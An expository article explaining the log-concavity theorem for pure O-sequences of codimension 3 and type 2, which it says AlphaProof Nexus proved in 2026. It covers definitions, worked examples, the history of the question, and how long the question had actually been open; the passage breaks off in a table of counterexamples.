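# The Hilbert function question that AlphaProof Nexus resolved in 2026: log-concavity of pure O-sequences of codimension 3 and type 2

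## What the question asks

In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Nexus had proved that every pure O-sequence of codimension 3 and type 2 is log-concave, a theorem about counting the divisors of monomials. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that the system found the proof and wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They say the question had been open for about fifteen years. Their paper also covers, among other things, nine open problems from Paul Erdős's collection and 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The journal *Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the study in October 2026, and Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) comment on it for the Science Media Center Germany in *KI in der Mathematik*.

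The question can be explained with multiplication and counting. The algebra that gives Hilbert functions their name is explained afterward.

### Divisors, degree by degree

A monomial is a product of whole-number powers of variables, with no number in front. Its degree is the sum of the exponents, so xy²z² has degree 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. We can write a monomial in x, y and z as the triple of its exponents, so (1,2,2) stands for xy²z². One monomial divides another when none of its exponents exceeds the corresponding exponent of the other. For example, yz² divides xy²z², but x² does not, because xy²z² contains only one factor of x. The monomial 1, whose exponents are all zero, divides every monomial.

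Now take two monomials of degree 5, xy²z² and x³yz, and collect every monomial that divides at least one of them.

| Degree | Monomials | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | x, y, z | 3 |
| 2 | x², xy, xz, y², yz, z² | 6 |
| 3 | x³, x²y, x²z, xy², xyz, xz², y²z, yz² | 8 |
| 4 | x³y, x³z, x²yz, xy²z, xyz², y²z² | 6 |
| 5 | xy²z², x³yz | 2 |

In degree 2, the list contains all six monomials in three variables. Of these, x² divides only x³yz, while y² and z² divide only xy²z². In degree 3, the list contains all ten monomials except y³ and z³. The monomial xyz divides both starting monomials but is counted once.

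Counting the divisors a second way confirms the table. In a divisor of xy²z², the exponent of x can be 0 or 1, and the exponents of y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 2 · 3 · 3 = 18 divisors. Plotted by their exponents on a three-dimensional grid, they fill a rectangular block, so the set of all divisors of a monomial is called a box. The box of x³yz has 4 · 2 · 2 = 16 points. The two boxes overlap in the eight divisors of xyz, so together they contain 18 + 16 − 8 = 26 points, which matches the sum of the table's last column. The same calculation works in each degree. In degrees 0 to 5, the first box has 1, 3, 5, 5, 3, 1 divisors, the second has 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1, and the overlap has 1, 3, 3, 1, 0, 0. Adding the first two lists and subtracting the third gives 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2.

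The set in the table is an order ideal, meaning a finite set of monomials that contains every divisor of each of its members. The set {1, x, xy} is not an order ideal because y divides xy but is missing. A maximal monomial is a member that divides no other member. In the table, the maximal monomials are the two that started the construction. The maximal monomials of any order ideal determine the whole set, because its members are exactly their divisors.

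An order ideal is pure when all its maximal monomials have the same degree. If x³ replaced x³yz in the example, the maximal monomials would have degrees 5 and 3, and the order ideal would not be pure. In a pure order ideal, this shared degree is called the socle degree and usually written e. The word "socle" comes from the algebra below. The codimension is the number of variables that occur, and the type is the number of maximal monomials.

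A pure O-sequence is a list (h₀, h₁, …, hₑ) in which hᵢ is the number of monomials of degree i in a pure order ideal. Its codimension is h₁, its type is hₑ, and its socle degree is e. For example, (1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2) has codimension 3, type 2 and socle degree 5.

Without the purity condition, the lists are called O-sequences, and F. S. Macaulay found an exact numerical test for them in 1927. No comparable test is known for pure O-sequences. *On the shape of a pure O-sequence* (Boij, Migliore and colleagues, 2010), the first systematic study of the subject, reports a widespread belief that a full description is "virtually hopeless". One reason is how much such a description would contain. For example, *Pure O-sequences* (Migliore, Nagel and Zanello, 2012) explains that it would decide for which sizes a finite projective plane exists, which is a major problem in geometry. A finite projective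 plane is a system of finitely many points and lines where any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines of three points each. If each point is a variable and each line is the product of its three variables, the seven products have 21 divisors of degree 2, one for each pair of points. This plane therefore exists if and only if (1, 7, 21, 7) is a pure O-sequence, and the same translation works for larger planes.

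Complete answers therefore exist for narrow families. For example, *A special class of pure O-sequences* (2024) classifies the sequences of the form (1, a, a, …). For other pure O-sequences, mathematicians ask about general features of shape, such as log-concavity.

### Log-concave and unimodal

A sequence is log-concave when the square of each inner term is at least the product of its two neighbours:

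hᵢ² ≥ hᵢ₋₁ · hᵢ₊₁ for every i with 0 < i < e.

The running example satisfies the inequality strictly at each of its four inner terms: 9 > 1 · 6 = 6 for the 3, 36 > 3 · 8 = 24 for the first 6, 64 > 6 · 6 = 36 for the 8, and 36 > 8 · 2 = 16 for the second 6. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the condition then requires that the graph of the logarithms never bend upwards. This is why it is called log-concavity.

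Unimodality is a weaker and more familiar condition. A unimodal sequence never rises again once it has fallen, so it has a single hill, possibly with a flat top. For positive numbers log-concavity implies it, and the quickest way to see why is to divide. If all terms are positive, hᵢ² ≥ hᵢ₋₁ · hᵢ₊₁ is the same as

hᵢ / hᵢ₋₁ ≥ hᵢ₊₁ / hᵢ,

so the factor by which the sequence grows from one term to the next can never increase. In the example the factors are 3, 2, 4/3, 3/4 and 1/3. Once a factor has dropped below 1, every later factor is below 1 too, and a sequence that has begun to fall keeps falling.

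If all the terms are positive, a log-concave sequence cannot fall and then rise again, but with zeros it can. For example, 1, 0, 0, 1 satisfies the inequality at both inner terms (0 ≥ 0 each time). The terms of a pure O-sequence are all positive, because removing variables one at a time from a monomial of degree e gives a divisor in every lower degree.

A unimodal sequence need not be log-concave. The sequence 10, 5, 4 is unimodal because it only falls, but it is not log-concave because 5² = 25 is less than 10 · 4 = 40. It falls by half and then by only a fifth, and log-concavity does not allow the proportional drop to shrink. In the running example, unimodality would allow any last term up to 6 after the terms 8 and 6. Log-concavity allows at most 4, because 8 · 5 = 40 exceeds 6² = 36.

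Boij and colleagues had already proved that every pure O-sequence of codimension 3 and type 2, which comes from two monomials in three variables, is unimodal, meaning it never rises again after it falls. *Log-concavity of level Hilbert functions and pure O-sequences* (Zanello, 2022) asked whether these sequences are also log-concave, a stronger condition that constrains how fast they rise and fall. This is exactly the question that AlphaProof Nexus later settled. Zanello noted that a positive answer would also give a new proof of unimodality.

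### The theorem

With the specialist terms replaced by their definitions, the theorem says this.

*Let m₁ and m₂ be two different monomials of the same degree e in the variables x, y and z. For each i, let hᵢ be the number of monomials of degree i that divide m₁ or m₂ or both. Then hᵢ² ≥ hᵢ₋₁ · hᵢ₊₁ for every i with 0 < i < e.*

Strictly, codimension 3 means that each of the three variables occurs in at least one of the two monomials. The written proof by Tsoukalas and colleagues does not use this restriction. It starts from any pure order ideal of exponent triples with two maximal members, so it also covers pairs such as x²y and xy², where z is absent. The two-variable case was already known, and Zanello credits it to earlier work by Anthony Iarrobino.

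The theorem is difficult to prove because it covers every pair of monomials and every inner term. Checking any one pair takes a few lines of arithmetic. There are 21 monomials of degree 5 in three variables, hence 210 pairs, which a person could check by hand. In degree 100 there are 5,151 monomials and more than thirteen million pairs, which a computer could still check easily. But the degree has no upper limit, so no finite number of checks could prove the theorem, although a single pair that failed would have disproved it.

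The result also doesn't follow from the case of one monomial. The divisor counts of a single box are always log-concave, but the sequence for two monomials is the sum of two such lists minus a third, and a sum of log-concave lists need not be log-concave. For example, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 4 are both log-concave, but their sum 2, 3, 5 is not, since 3² = 9 is less than 2 × 5 = 10. So a proof has to use something particular about two boxes of equal degree in three dimensions. Zanello's counterexamples with two monomials in four variables confirm that the number of dimensions matters.

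### The same question in algebra

The literature usually states all this in terms of algebras, which is where the term "Hilbert function" comes from. The running example can illustrate the translation.

The polynomial ring k[x,y,z] is the set of all polynomials in three variables with coefficients in a field k, such as the rational numbers. An ideal in this ring is a non-empty set of polynomials that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial. Let I be the set of polynomials whose monomials are all missing from the table above. This set is an ideal because if a monomial divides neither xy²z² nor x³yz, then no multiple of it divides either of them. I is called a monomial ideal because it is generated by monomials, namely x⁴, y³, z³, x²y² and x²z². A monomial is missing from the table exactly when at least one of these five divides it.

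(The similar names are a trap. An order ideal contains all divisors of its members, and an ideal of a ring contains all multiples. In this construction each is the complement of the other among the monomials.)

Arithmetic in the quotient A = k[x,y,z]/I is ordinary polynomial arithmetic, except that everything in I equals zero. For example, x · xyz is x²yz in A, but y · y²z is 0 because y³z is in I. The elements of A are the linear combinations of the 26 monomials in the table, so A has dimension 26 as a vector space. Because this dimension is finite, A is an Artinian algebra. It is also a graded algebra because it splits into layers by degree.

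The Hilbert function of a graded algebra lists the dimensions of its layers. The 8 monomials of degree 3 in the table form a basis of the layer of degree 3, so that layer has dimension 8. The same holds in every degree, so the Hilbert function is the list of divisor counts, 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2. The choice of the field k does not affect it, as Zanello points out, because the number of divisors of a monomial does not depend on the coefficients.

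Purity can be stated in terms of the socle of A, which consists of the elements that become zero when multiplied by each of x, y and z. For example, xy²z² is in the socle. Multiplying it by x gives x²y²z², which is zero because x²y² is zero, and multiplying it by y or z gives a multiple of y³ or z³, which are also zero. A similar calculation shows that x³yz is in the socle. The monomial xyz is not, because x · xyz is nonzero. In general, a monomial is in the socle exactly when it is maximal in the order ideal. These maximal monomials span the socle, because multiplying by a variable sends different monomials to different monomials, so the terms of a linear combination cannot cancel.

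A level algebra is a finite-dimensional graded algebra whose socle lies in a single degree. A quotient by a monomial ideal is level when all its maximal monomials have the same degree, which is the definition of purity. The type of a level algebra is the dimension of its socle, here 2, and in the monomial case it equals the number of maximal monomials. Level algebras of type 1 are called Gorenstein algebras. As Migliore and colleagues set out in their survey, pure O-sequences are the Hilbert functions of monomial Artinian level algebras.

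The word "monomial" in that line matters because most level algebras are not monomial. A construction that goes back to Macaulay produces all level algebras. It replaces the monomials of degree e with any polynomials whose terms all have degree e, and replaces divisors with partial derivatives of every order. The Hilbert function of the resulting level algebra gives, for each degree, the dimension of the space spanned by the derivatives of that degree. When the chosen polynomials are monomials, the derivatives are the divisors again, up to constant factors. For example, differentiating xy²z² with respect to y gives 2xyz².

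Over the rational numbers, the polynomial x⁵ + y⁵ + z⁵ shows how much wider this class is. Its first derivatives are multiples of x⁴, y⁴ and z⁴, its second derivatives are multiples of x³, y³ and z³, and so on, so its Hilbert function is 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1. No monomial has these divisor counts, because the only monomials of degree 5 that contain all three variables are, up to renaming the variables, x³yz and x²y²z, which have four and five divisors of degree 2, respectively.

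Zanello asked whether log-concavity holds in codimension 3 and type 2, both for all level algebras and for monomial ones. A positive answer for all level algebras would also have settled the monomial case, but not vice versa. The 2026 theorem answers the monomial question. Short descriptions that mention only "a question on Hilbert functions" don't distinguish between the two.

### Why the reports speak of algebraic geometry

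Tsoukalas and colleagues present the result under the heading of algebraic geometry, and the coverage does the same. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* calls it "a 15-year-old question about Hilbert functions in algebraic geometry", and Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* lists algebraic geometry among the fields where the system has contributed results.

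The question takes some of its vocabulary from algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that polynomial equations describe and uses Hilbert functions as a standard tool. For a curve in projective space, for example, the values of the Hilbert function eventually grow at a constant rate, which is the degree of the curve. In the running example the equations are x⁴ = 0, y³ = 0, z³ = 0, x²y² = 0 and x²z² = 0, and their only common solution is x = y = z = 0. The shape is therefore a single point in three-dimensional space. It has three dimensions fewer than the space around it, which is where "codimension 3" comes from. The only geometry here is that single point. The algebra has 26 dimensions because the point counts as a solution 26 times, and the theorem concerns how those 26 dimensions are distributed over the degrees.

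Zanello places the subject in combinatorial commutative algebra, which uses counting problems to study rings and ideals, and vice versa. The subject codes on Zanello's paper, from the classification that mathematical journals share, all belong to commutative algebra or combinatorics. The monograph by Boij and colleagues has one algebraic geometry code among its secondary ones, and a result in it justifies that code. A standard technique converts a monomial algebra of this kind into a finite set of points in projective space. Boij and colleagues used it to turn their sequences with many separate peaks into sets of points whose counting sequences have just as many peaks. The 2026 proof does not use this conversion and works throughout with exponents and inequalities between whole numbers.

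## Where the question came from and how long it was open

The definition of a pure O-sequence dates from 1977, and specialists have studied the case of two monomials in three variables closely since about 2010. As far as is known, the question of whether the sequences in this case are log-concave first appeared in print in 2022. The age that Tsoukalas and colleagues give for the question, about fifteen years, is closer to the age of the research on this case.

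### Stanley's papers of 1977 and 1978

Richard Stanley introduced pure O-sequences and level algebras in his 1977 paper "Cohen-Macaulay Complexes". Much of the later interest in these sequences comes from a conjecture in that paper about matroids. A matroid is a family of subsets of a finite set that share key properties with the linearly independent subsets of a list of vectors. Every subset of a member is also a member, and within any part of that set, the members that cannot be extended all have the same size. A fixed formula turns the number of members of each size into a list of numbers called the h-vector of the matroid. Stanley conjectured that every such h-vector is a pure O-sequence. If he is right, anything that holds for all pure O-sequences also holds for the h-vectors of matroids. Migliore and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the conjecture had motivated much of the algebraic work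 on matroids for 35 years and was still open in general.

Stanley also gave the first example of a pure O-sequence that is not unimodal: 1, 505, 2065, 3395, 3325, 3493. It falls from 3395 to 3325 and then rises to 3493, so it is not log-concave either. The example has 505 variables and 3,493 maximal monomials, which left open how few of each are enough for this to happen.

A second paper by Stanley, "Hilbert functions of graded algebras" (1978), dealt with Gorenstein algebras, the level algebras of type 1. It gave an example in thirteen variables with the Hilbert function 1, 13, 12, 13, 1, which again has a dip. No such dip can occur in three variables. Using a structure theorem by David Buchsbaum and David Eisenbud, Stanley showed that the Gorenstein sequences of codimension 3 are exactly the symmetric sequences whose first differences, taken over the first half, form an O-sequence. This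 means that the differences count the monomials of some order ideal, pure or not. The work on log-concavity more than forty years later started from this description.

### The first half and the second half

Takayuki Hibi and Tamás Hausel later found rules for the first half of a pure O-sequence, up to about degree e/2. In 1989 Hibi proved that hᵢ ≤ hⱼ whenever i ≤ j ≤ e − i. The sequence therefore cannot fall in its first half, and no term hᵢ in that half exceeds its mirror image hₑ₋ᵢ. In the running example 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2, the mirror pairs satisfy 1 ≤ 2, 3 ≤ 6 and 6 ≤ 8.

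In 2005 Hausel proved the stronger result that the first differences over the first half form an O-sequence, as they do for Gorenstein algebras in three variables. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property differentiable. In the running example the differences up to degree 3 are 1, 2, 3, 2, and they count, by degree, the monomials in the order ideal {1, x, y, x², xy, y², x³, x²y}. Boij and colleagues proved the converse, that every finite differentiable O-sequence is the first half of some pure O-sequence, in their memoir, which they circulated in March 2010 and published in 2012. Together the two results completely determine which first halves can occur.

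The second half is much less constrained, and a simple example in the memoir dips there. It starts with all 70 monomials of degree 4 in five variables, which have 1, 5, 15, 35 and 70 divisors in degrees 0 to 4. It then adds eleven monomials, each the product of four new variables of its own. Each of these contributes 4, 6, 4 and 1 further divisors in degrees 1 to 4, so the totals are 1, 49, 81, 79, 81. The sequence is pure because all 81 maximal monomials have degree 4, but it falls from 81 to 79 in degree 3 before rising again.

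Dips also occur in three variables. Boij and Zanello had earlier found the pure O-sequence 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 33, 36, 37, 36, 36, 37, which has socle degree 12 and type 37. The smallest type for which Boij and colleagues knew of a dip in three variables was 14. Their examples with many peaks have a very large type, so they asked what a small type would guarantee, starting with type 2.

### What the memoir proved for two monomials in three variables

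The memoir first gives a formula for these sequences. With the variables suitably renamed, each sequence is the sum of two box sequences, one of them shifted to start in a later degree. In the running example, the box of xy²z² has the divisor counts 1, 3, 5, 5, 3, 1. The divisors of x³yz outside this box are those divisible by x², which are x² times the divisors of xyz. They add 1, 3, 3, 1, starting in degree 2, and the sum is again 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2.

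The main theorem says that the algebras behind these sequences have the weak Lefschetz property when the field of coefficients has characteristic zero, as the rational numbers do. The property is named after the hard Lefschetz theorem of algebraic geometry. Multiplying by a linear form L, a combination of the variables such as x + y + z, sends each layer of a graded algebra into the next. The algebra has the weak Lefschetz property if, for some L, each of these maps is injective or surjective. A map is injective if different elements have different images, and surjective if every element of the next layer is the image of some element.

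For a monomial algebra over an infinite field, the only linear form one has to test is the sum of the variables, here L = x + y + z. In the running example, the last multiplication map goes from dimension 6 to dimension 2. It sends x³y, x³z and x²yz to x³yz, and xy²z, xyz² and y²z² to xy²z², because all the other products are zero in this algebra. Both monomials of degree 5 are images, so the map is surjective.

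Unimodality follows from the property. Suppose the map from degree j to degree j + 1 is surjective. Any monomial of degree j + 2 is a variable times a monomial of degree j + 1, and the latter equals L · a for some a of degree j. The monomial of degree j + 2 is therefore L times an element of degree j + 1, so the next map is also surjective, and by the same reasoning so is every later map. The maps before the first surjective one must be injective. Dimension cannot fall under an injective map or rise under a surjective one, so the dimensions never fall up to a certain degree and never rise afterwards.

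The property also limits the size of the steps. Where multiplication by L is injective, the difference between two neighbouring dimensions is the dimension of a layer of the quotient A/LA. Setting L to zero removes one variable, so this quotient is an algebra in two variables, and the differences form an O-sequence. A pure O-sequence of codimension 3 and type 2 is therefore differentiable up to its peak, which can lie beyond the first half that Hausel's theorem covers. After the peak it may stay constant for a while, but once it starts to fall, it falls strictly until it reaches zero, because the algebra is level.

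The characteristic of the field can affect whether multiplication by a linear form is injective or surjective. For example, the algebra of the single monomial xyz has x² = y² = z² = 0 and layers of dimension 1, 3, 3 and 1. If L = x + y + z, then L² = 2(xy + xz + yz), which is zero in a field where 2 = 0. Multiplication by L then sends the non-zero element L to zero, so the map between the two layers of dimension 3 is neither injective nor surjective. The same happens with every other non-zero linear form. But the sequence of dimensions is the same over every field, so anything proved about it in characteristic zero holds in every characteristic.

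Migliore and two of his four co-authors on the memoir later called the proof of the theorem "surprisingly long and intricate". Every monomial level algebra has the weak Lefschetz property if it has at most two variables, type 1, or codimension 3 and type 2. For every other combination of codimension and type, the memoir constructs an algebra that lacks the property, so the method does not extend further. Unimodality can hold without the property, and in 2012 Bernadette Boyle proved it by other means for three monomials in three variables and for two monomials in four variables.

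### What the specialists were asking in 2010 and 2012

The weak Lefschetz property does not imply log-concavity, because it doesn't control how fast the sequence falls. For example, the stretch 10, 5, 4 meets all the property's requirements for the falling part but is not log-concave.

The group's published questions at the time were mostly about other things. The memoir's central conjecture was that if two pure O-sequences agree in every degree but one, then every whole number between their two values in that degree also gives a pure O-sequence. The memoir includes a proof up to socle degree 3. Alexandru Constantinescu and Matteo Varbaro soon found a counterexample in four variables, with socle degree 6. The list (1, 4, 10, 13, h, 9, 3) is a pure O-sequence when h is 12 or 14, but a computer search showed that it is not one when h is 13.

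The memoir's closing chapter also raises the question of whether all pure O-sequences of type 2 are unimodal, in any number of variables. Log-concavity comes up there in a question about matroids that Stanley had included in a list of problems for the year 2000. The survey by Migliore and colleagues draws largely on the memoir and ends with seven open problems. Five concern unimodality or its failure, one is about roughly how many pure O-sequences of a given socle degree and type there are, and the last is Stanley's question of whether the sequences that come from matroids are unimodal or even log-concave. The list does not include log-concavity for two monomials in three variables.

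June Huh and Eric Katz had just proved results that imply log-concavity for matroids that come from lists of vectors. This breakthrough made matroids a natural setting for questions about log-concavity, and it later helped prompt the question about Hilbert functions.

### The question appears in 2022

Chris McDaniel proposed the problem of determining which Gorenstein sequences are log-concave, and pointed Anthony Iarrobino to one of Huh's papers. In *Log-concave Gorenstein sequences*, whose first version is dated July 21, 2022, Iarrobino (2022) showed that all Gorenstein sequences of codimension 3 are log-concave but some of codimension 4 are not. One of the exceptions contains the consecutive terms 56, 63, 71, which break log-concavity because 56 · 71 = 3976 is larger than 63² = 3969.

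The proof for codimension 3 is short, and it explains which part of the later question was hard. By Stanley's description, the first differences over the first half of the sequence are the Hilbert function of an algebra in two variables. Such a function begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to some number, and after that it never rises. While the differences are still growing by one each time, the terms of the sequence are the triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, which are log-concave. From then on, write δ for the difference hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁. The next difference is at most δ, so

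hᵢ₋₁ · hᵢ₊₁ ≤ (hᵢ − δ)(hᵢ + δ) = hᵢ² − δ² ≤ hᵢ².

A Gorenstein sequence is symmetric, so its second half needs no separate argument.

Most of this carries over to pure O-sequences. Zanello pointed out that, because of Hausel's theorem, the same argument proves log-concavity throughout the first half of every pure O-sequence of codimension 3. For type 2, the argument extends up to the peak, since the memoir's theorem shows that the sequence is differentiable that far. At the peak, neither neighbour is larger than the middle term, so the inequality holds there too. The remaining case is the descent. The sequence 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2 is not symmetric, so we can't simply reflect what we know about its ascent onto its descent.

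Iarrobino's first version dealt only with Gorenstein algebras. A revised version, which cites an October 2022 paper by Zanello, adds a section on level algebras. There Iarrobino proves that all level sequences of codimension 2 are log-concave, and so are all "compressed" level sequences, whose terms are as large as the codimension, type and socle degree allow. For codimension 3, type 2 and socle degree 5, the compressed sequence is 1, 3, 6, 10, 6, 2. The running example differs only in its fourth term, which is 8 instead of 10.

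For pure O-sequences of codimension 3 and type 2, Iarrobino recalls the weak Lefschetz property and the memoir's formula, and adds that "it remains to see if these sequences are log-concave". The acknowledgements indicate that the question came from Juan Migliore, a coauthor of the memoir, who had asked Iarrobino about log-concavity for pure O-sequences of low type in codimension 3.

The October paper by Zanello, who also co-wrote the memoir, takes up two general questions that Iarrobino's work had left open. For a given codimension and type, are all level Hilbert functions log-concave, and are all pure O-sequences log-concave? Zanello settled many cases and ended with a list of problems. The first is "Are all pure O-sequences of codimension 3 and type 2 log-concave?" Zanello called this "perhaps the main case left open" and did not predict the answer. No earlier dated statement of the exact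 question is known. The *Journal of Commutative Algebra* published the paper in 2024.

### How old the question was

In their introduction, Tsoukalas and colleagues call the problem a "15-year-old open question", and later they say that it had been well known and open for about fifteen years. In their supplement they write, more cautiously, that the question had been open for over a decade, and they mention fifteen years of intensive study of the subject. In this context, their main text cites Stanley's 1978 paper, the memoir and Zanello's paper, which have very different dates.

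| Date | Event | Time before May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Stanley introduces pure O-sequences | about 49 years |
| March 2010 | Boij and colleagues circulate the memoir, with the proof of unimodality | 16 years |
| 2012 | The memoir appears in print | about 14 years |
| October 2022 | Zanello poses the question as a numbered problem | about 3½ years |
| October 2022 or later | Iarrobino states it in a revised version that cites Zanello's paper | at most about 3½ years |

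The figure of fifteen years is roughly the age of the memoir, which proved unimodality but left the stronger property, log-concavity, unproved. People usually date an open question from when somebody asked it, because its age is supposed to suggest how long others have had to try. If being unproved were enough to make a question open, this one would have been open since its terms were defined, almost fifty years ago.

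There is also good evidence that specialists were not working on log-concavity for these sequences in the years after the memoir. Zanello, a coauthor of the memoir, said in 2022 that before Iarrobino's paper "little attention was paid to log-concavity" of level Hilbert functions. Someone may have asked the question earlier in conversation, since log-concavity was already a standard theme in combinatorics when Stanley surveyed it in 1989, and it is an obvious step from unimodality. Still, Iarrobino mentions Migliore's question only in the revised version, and neither Iarrobino nor Zanello attributes it to an earlier source.

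The printed evidence suggests that the question had been open for about three and a half years, and that the sequences it concerns had been studied closely for about sixteen. The supplement's remark about fifteen years of study is a fair description of the subject. But no known printed statement of the question is old enough to support the claim that it had been open for fifteen years, or even for over a decade.

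A related question dates from 2010, when Boij and colleagues asked whether every pure O-sequence of type 2 is unimodal, whatever the number of variables. They proved this for three variables and Boyle proved it for four, but the question was still open for five or more when Zanello wrote about it in 2022. The 2026 theorem does not help with those cases, and it cannot be extended to them, because log-concavity fails for some pairs of monomials in every codimension from 4 upwards.

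## Where log-concavity holds and where it fails

Pure O-sequences are always log-concave when there is only one monomial or at most two variables. Zanello found that log-concavity can fail for two monomials in any number of variables from four up, and for four monomials in three variables. That left the cases of two and three monomials in three variables open, and AlphaProof Nexus has settled the case of two.

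For level algebras in general, Zanello's classification left only the case of codimension 3 and type 2 open. The classification relies partly on older examples of level sequences that fall and then rise. Weiss (2007), in *Some Non-Unimodal Level Algebras*, constructed such sequences in codimension 3 for every type 5 and above, and in codimensions 4 and 5 for every type 3 and above.

The table shows what was known in 2026. "Holds" means that every sequence with that codimension and type is log-concave, and "fails" means that at least one is not. The only entry known to have changed since Zanello's paper is the one for pure O-sequences of codimension 3 and type 2.

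| Codimension r | Type | Pure O-sequences | All level algebras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | holds (every term is 1) | holds (every term is 1) |
| 2 | any | holds (Iarrobino) | holds (Iarrobino) |
| 3 | 1 | holds (Zanello) | holds (Iarrobino) |
| 3 | 2 | holds (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | open (Zanello) |
| 3 | 3 | open (Zanello) | fails (Zanello) |
| 3 | 4 | fails (Zanello) | fails (Zanello) |
| 3 | 5 or more | fails for type 14 (Migliore and colleagues), open in general (Zanello) | fails (Weiss) |
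| 4 or more | 1 | holds (Zanello) | fails (Iarrobino for r = 4, Zanello for the rest) |
| 4 or more | 2 to r + 1 | fails (Zanello) | fails (Zanello) |
| 4 or more | r + 2 or more | open in general (Zanello) | fails (Zanello) |

### One monomial

To choose a divisor of a monomial, we choose an exponent for each variable independently. The divisor counts are therefore the coefficients of a product with one factor for each variable. For xy²z² the product is

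(1 + q)(1 + q + q²)(1 + q + q²) = 1 + 3q + 5q² + 5q³ + 3q⁴ + q⁵,

where the power of q records the degree. The coefficients of each factor are all 1, so each factor is log-concave. Zanello's proof for type 1 combines this product with a general fact, that multiplying log-concave polynomials with positive coefficients gives another log-concave polynomial.

*Characteristic polynomial of M̄₀,ₙ and log-concavity* (2025) includes a slightly more general version, which allows zero coefficients as long as none lies between two positive ones. This condition is necessary. The coefficients of 1 + q³, which are 1, 0, 0, 1, satisfy the log-concavity inequality, but the product (1 + q)(1 + q³) has coefficients 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, which violate it because 0² < 1 · 1.

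For the factors that occur here, the fact has a short direct proof. Multiplying by 1 + q + … + qᵃ replaces each coefficient with the sum of itself and the previous a coefficients. In the example, the factor for x has coefficients 1, 1. Multiplying by 1 + q + q² gives 1, 2, 2, 1, and multiplying by it again gives 1, 3, 5, 5, 3, 1. So it is enough to show that taking such sums preserves log-concavity.

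Let h be a log-concave list of positive numbers, with zeros beyond its ends. The growth factors of h never increase, so moving two positions further apart never increases the product of their terms. In symbols, h(p) · h(q) ≥ h(p+1) · h(q−1) whenever q ≤ p. Now let H(i) = h(i) + … + h(i−a) be the new list, and define

S = h(i) + … + h(i−a+1) and T = h(i−1) + … + h(i−a).

Then H(i) equals both h(i) + T and S + h(i−a), while H(i−1) = T + h(i−a−1) and H(i+1) = S + h(i+1). Multiplying out gives

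H(i)² − H(i−1) · H(i+1) = [h(i) · S − h(i+1) · T] + [h(i−a) · T − h(i−a−1) · S] + [h(i) · h(i−a) − h(i+1) · h(i−a−1)].

No bracket is negative, because we can match every product after its minus sign with a product before the sign whose two positions are closer together. For S and T, we match the terms in order, h(i) with h(i−1) and so on.

### Two variables

In two variables, pure O-sequences are concave, meaning that the difference from one term to the next never increases. This property is stronger than log-concavity.

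We can write the monomials of degree e in a row as yᵉ, xyᵉ⁻¹, …, xᵉ. The maximal monomials occupy some of the e + 1 places, and the missing monomials form gaps between them and at the ends. A monomial of degree e − 1 is missing exactly when its multiples by x and by y are both missing, and these two multiples are neighbours in the row. A gap of length g in degree e therefore leaves a gap of length g − 1 in degree e − 1, g − 2 in degree e − 2, and so on until it closes.

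As the degree increases, each gap opens at some point and then widens by one with each degree. The row also grows by one place each time, so the change from one term of the sequence to the next is 1 minus the number of open gaps. Open gaps never close, so this change never increases.

For example, x²y³ and x⁵ leave two gaps of length 2 in degree 5, {y⁵, xy⁴} and {x³y², x⁴y}. Both gaps first appear in degree 4. The sequence is 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, with changes 1, 1, 1, −1, −1.

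A concave sequence of positive numbers is also log-concave. The average of any term's two neighbours is at most the term, and the product of two positive numbers is at most the square of their average, so the product of the neighbours is at most the square of the term.

In three variables, concavity can fail at the very start. The sequence 1, 3, 6, 10 rises by 2, then 3, then 4.

### What can go wrong with more monomials

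A second monomial introduces a sum of lists of divisor counts, and the sum of two log-concave lists need not be log-concave. This is easiest to see when one list falls while the other rises. For example, 4, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 4 are both log-concave, but their sum, 5, 4, 5, is not. The effect is weaker for monomials of equal degree, because each monomial's divisor counts are symmetric and all the lists have the same midpoint. But past the midpoint, one list can fall quickly while another stays level.

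Suppose we add a constant ℓ to each of three consecutive terms a, b, c. Then

(b + ℓ)² − (a + ℓ)(c + ℓ) = (b² − ac) − (a + c − 2b)ℓ.

Adding the same number ℓ to three consecutive terms a, b, c of a log-concave sequence can break log-concavity, because (b + ℓ)² − (a + ℓ)(c + ℓ) = b² − ac + ℓ(2b − a − c). If a + c is greater than 2b, a large enough ℓ makes the right-hand side negative. For example, 8, 28, 56 is log-concave, but adding 45 to each term gives 53, 73, 101, which is not, since 73² = 5329 is less than 53 · 101 = 5353. *Building sets, Chow rings, and their Hilbert series* (2025) describes this method and applies it to algebras built from matroids.

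Boxes in three variables have suitable terms. If all three exponents are large, every monomial of low degree is a divisor, so the counts begin with the triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and, by symmetry, end with 15, 10, 6, 3, 1. For three consecutive triangular numbers a, b, c, a + c − 2b is 1 and b² − ac is b. With 6, 10 and 15, for example, 10² − 6 · 15 = 10. The right-hand side above is then b − ℓ, so log-concavity fails exactly when the added constant ℓ exceeds the middle term b. Zanello proved this criterion as a lemma and used it for nearly all the new counterexamples.

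The constant comes from a monomial with one very large exponent. Its box is long and thin, so it has the same number of divisors in most degrees. For example, the divisor counts by degree for x¹⁰yz are 1, 3, then nine 4s, then 3, 1.

### Four monomials in three variables

Zanello's family for codimension 3 and type 4 has one member in every degree from 12 upwards. In degree 12 the monomials are x⁴y⁴z⁴, x¹⁰yz, xy¹⁰z and xyz¹⁰. No two of them share a divisor of degree greater than 6, so in the last five degrees the counts simply add up:

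| Degree | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴y⁴z⁴ | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
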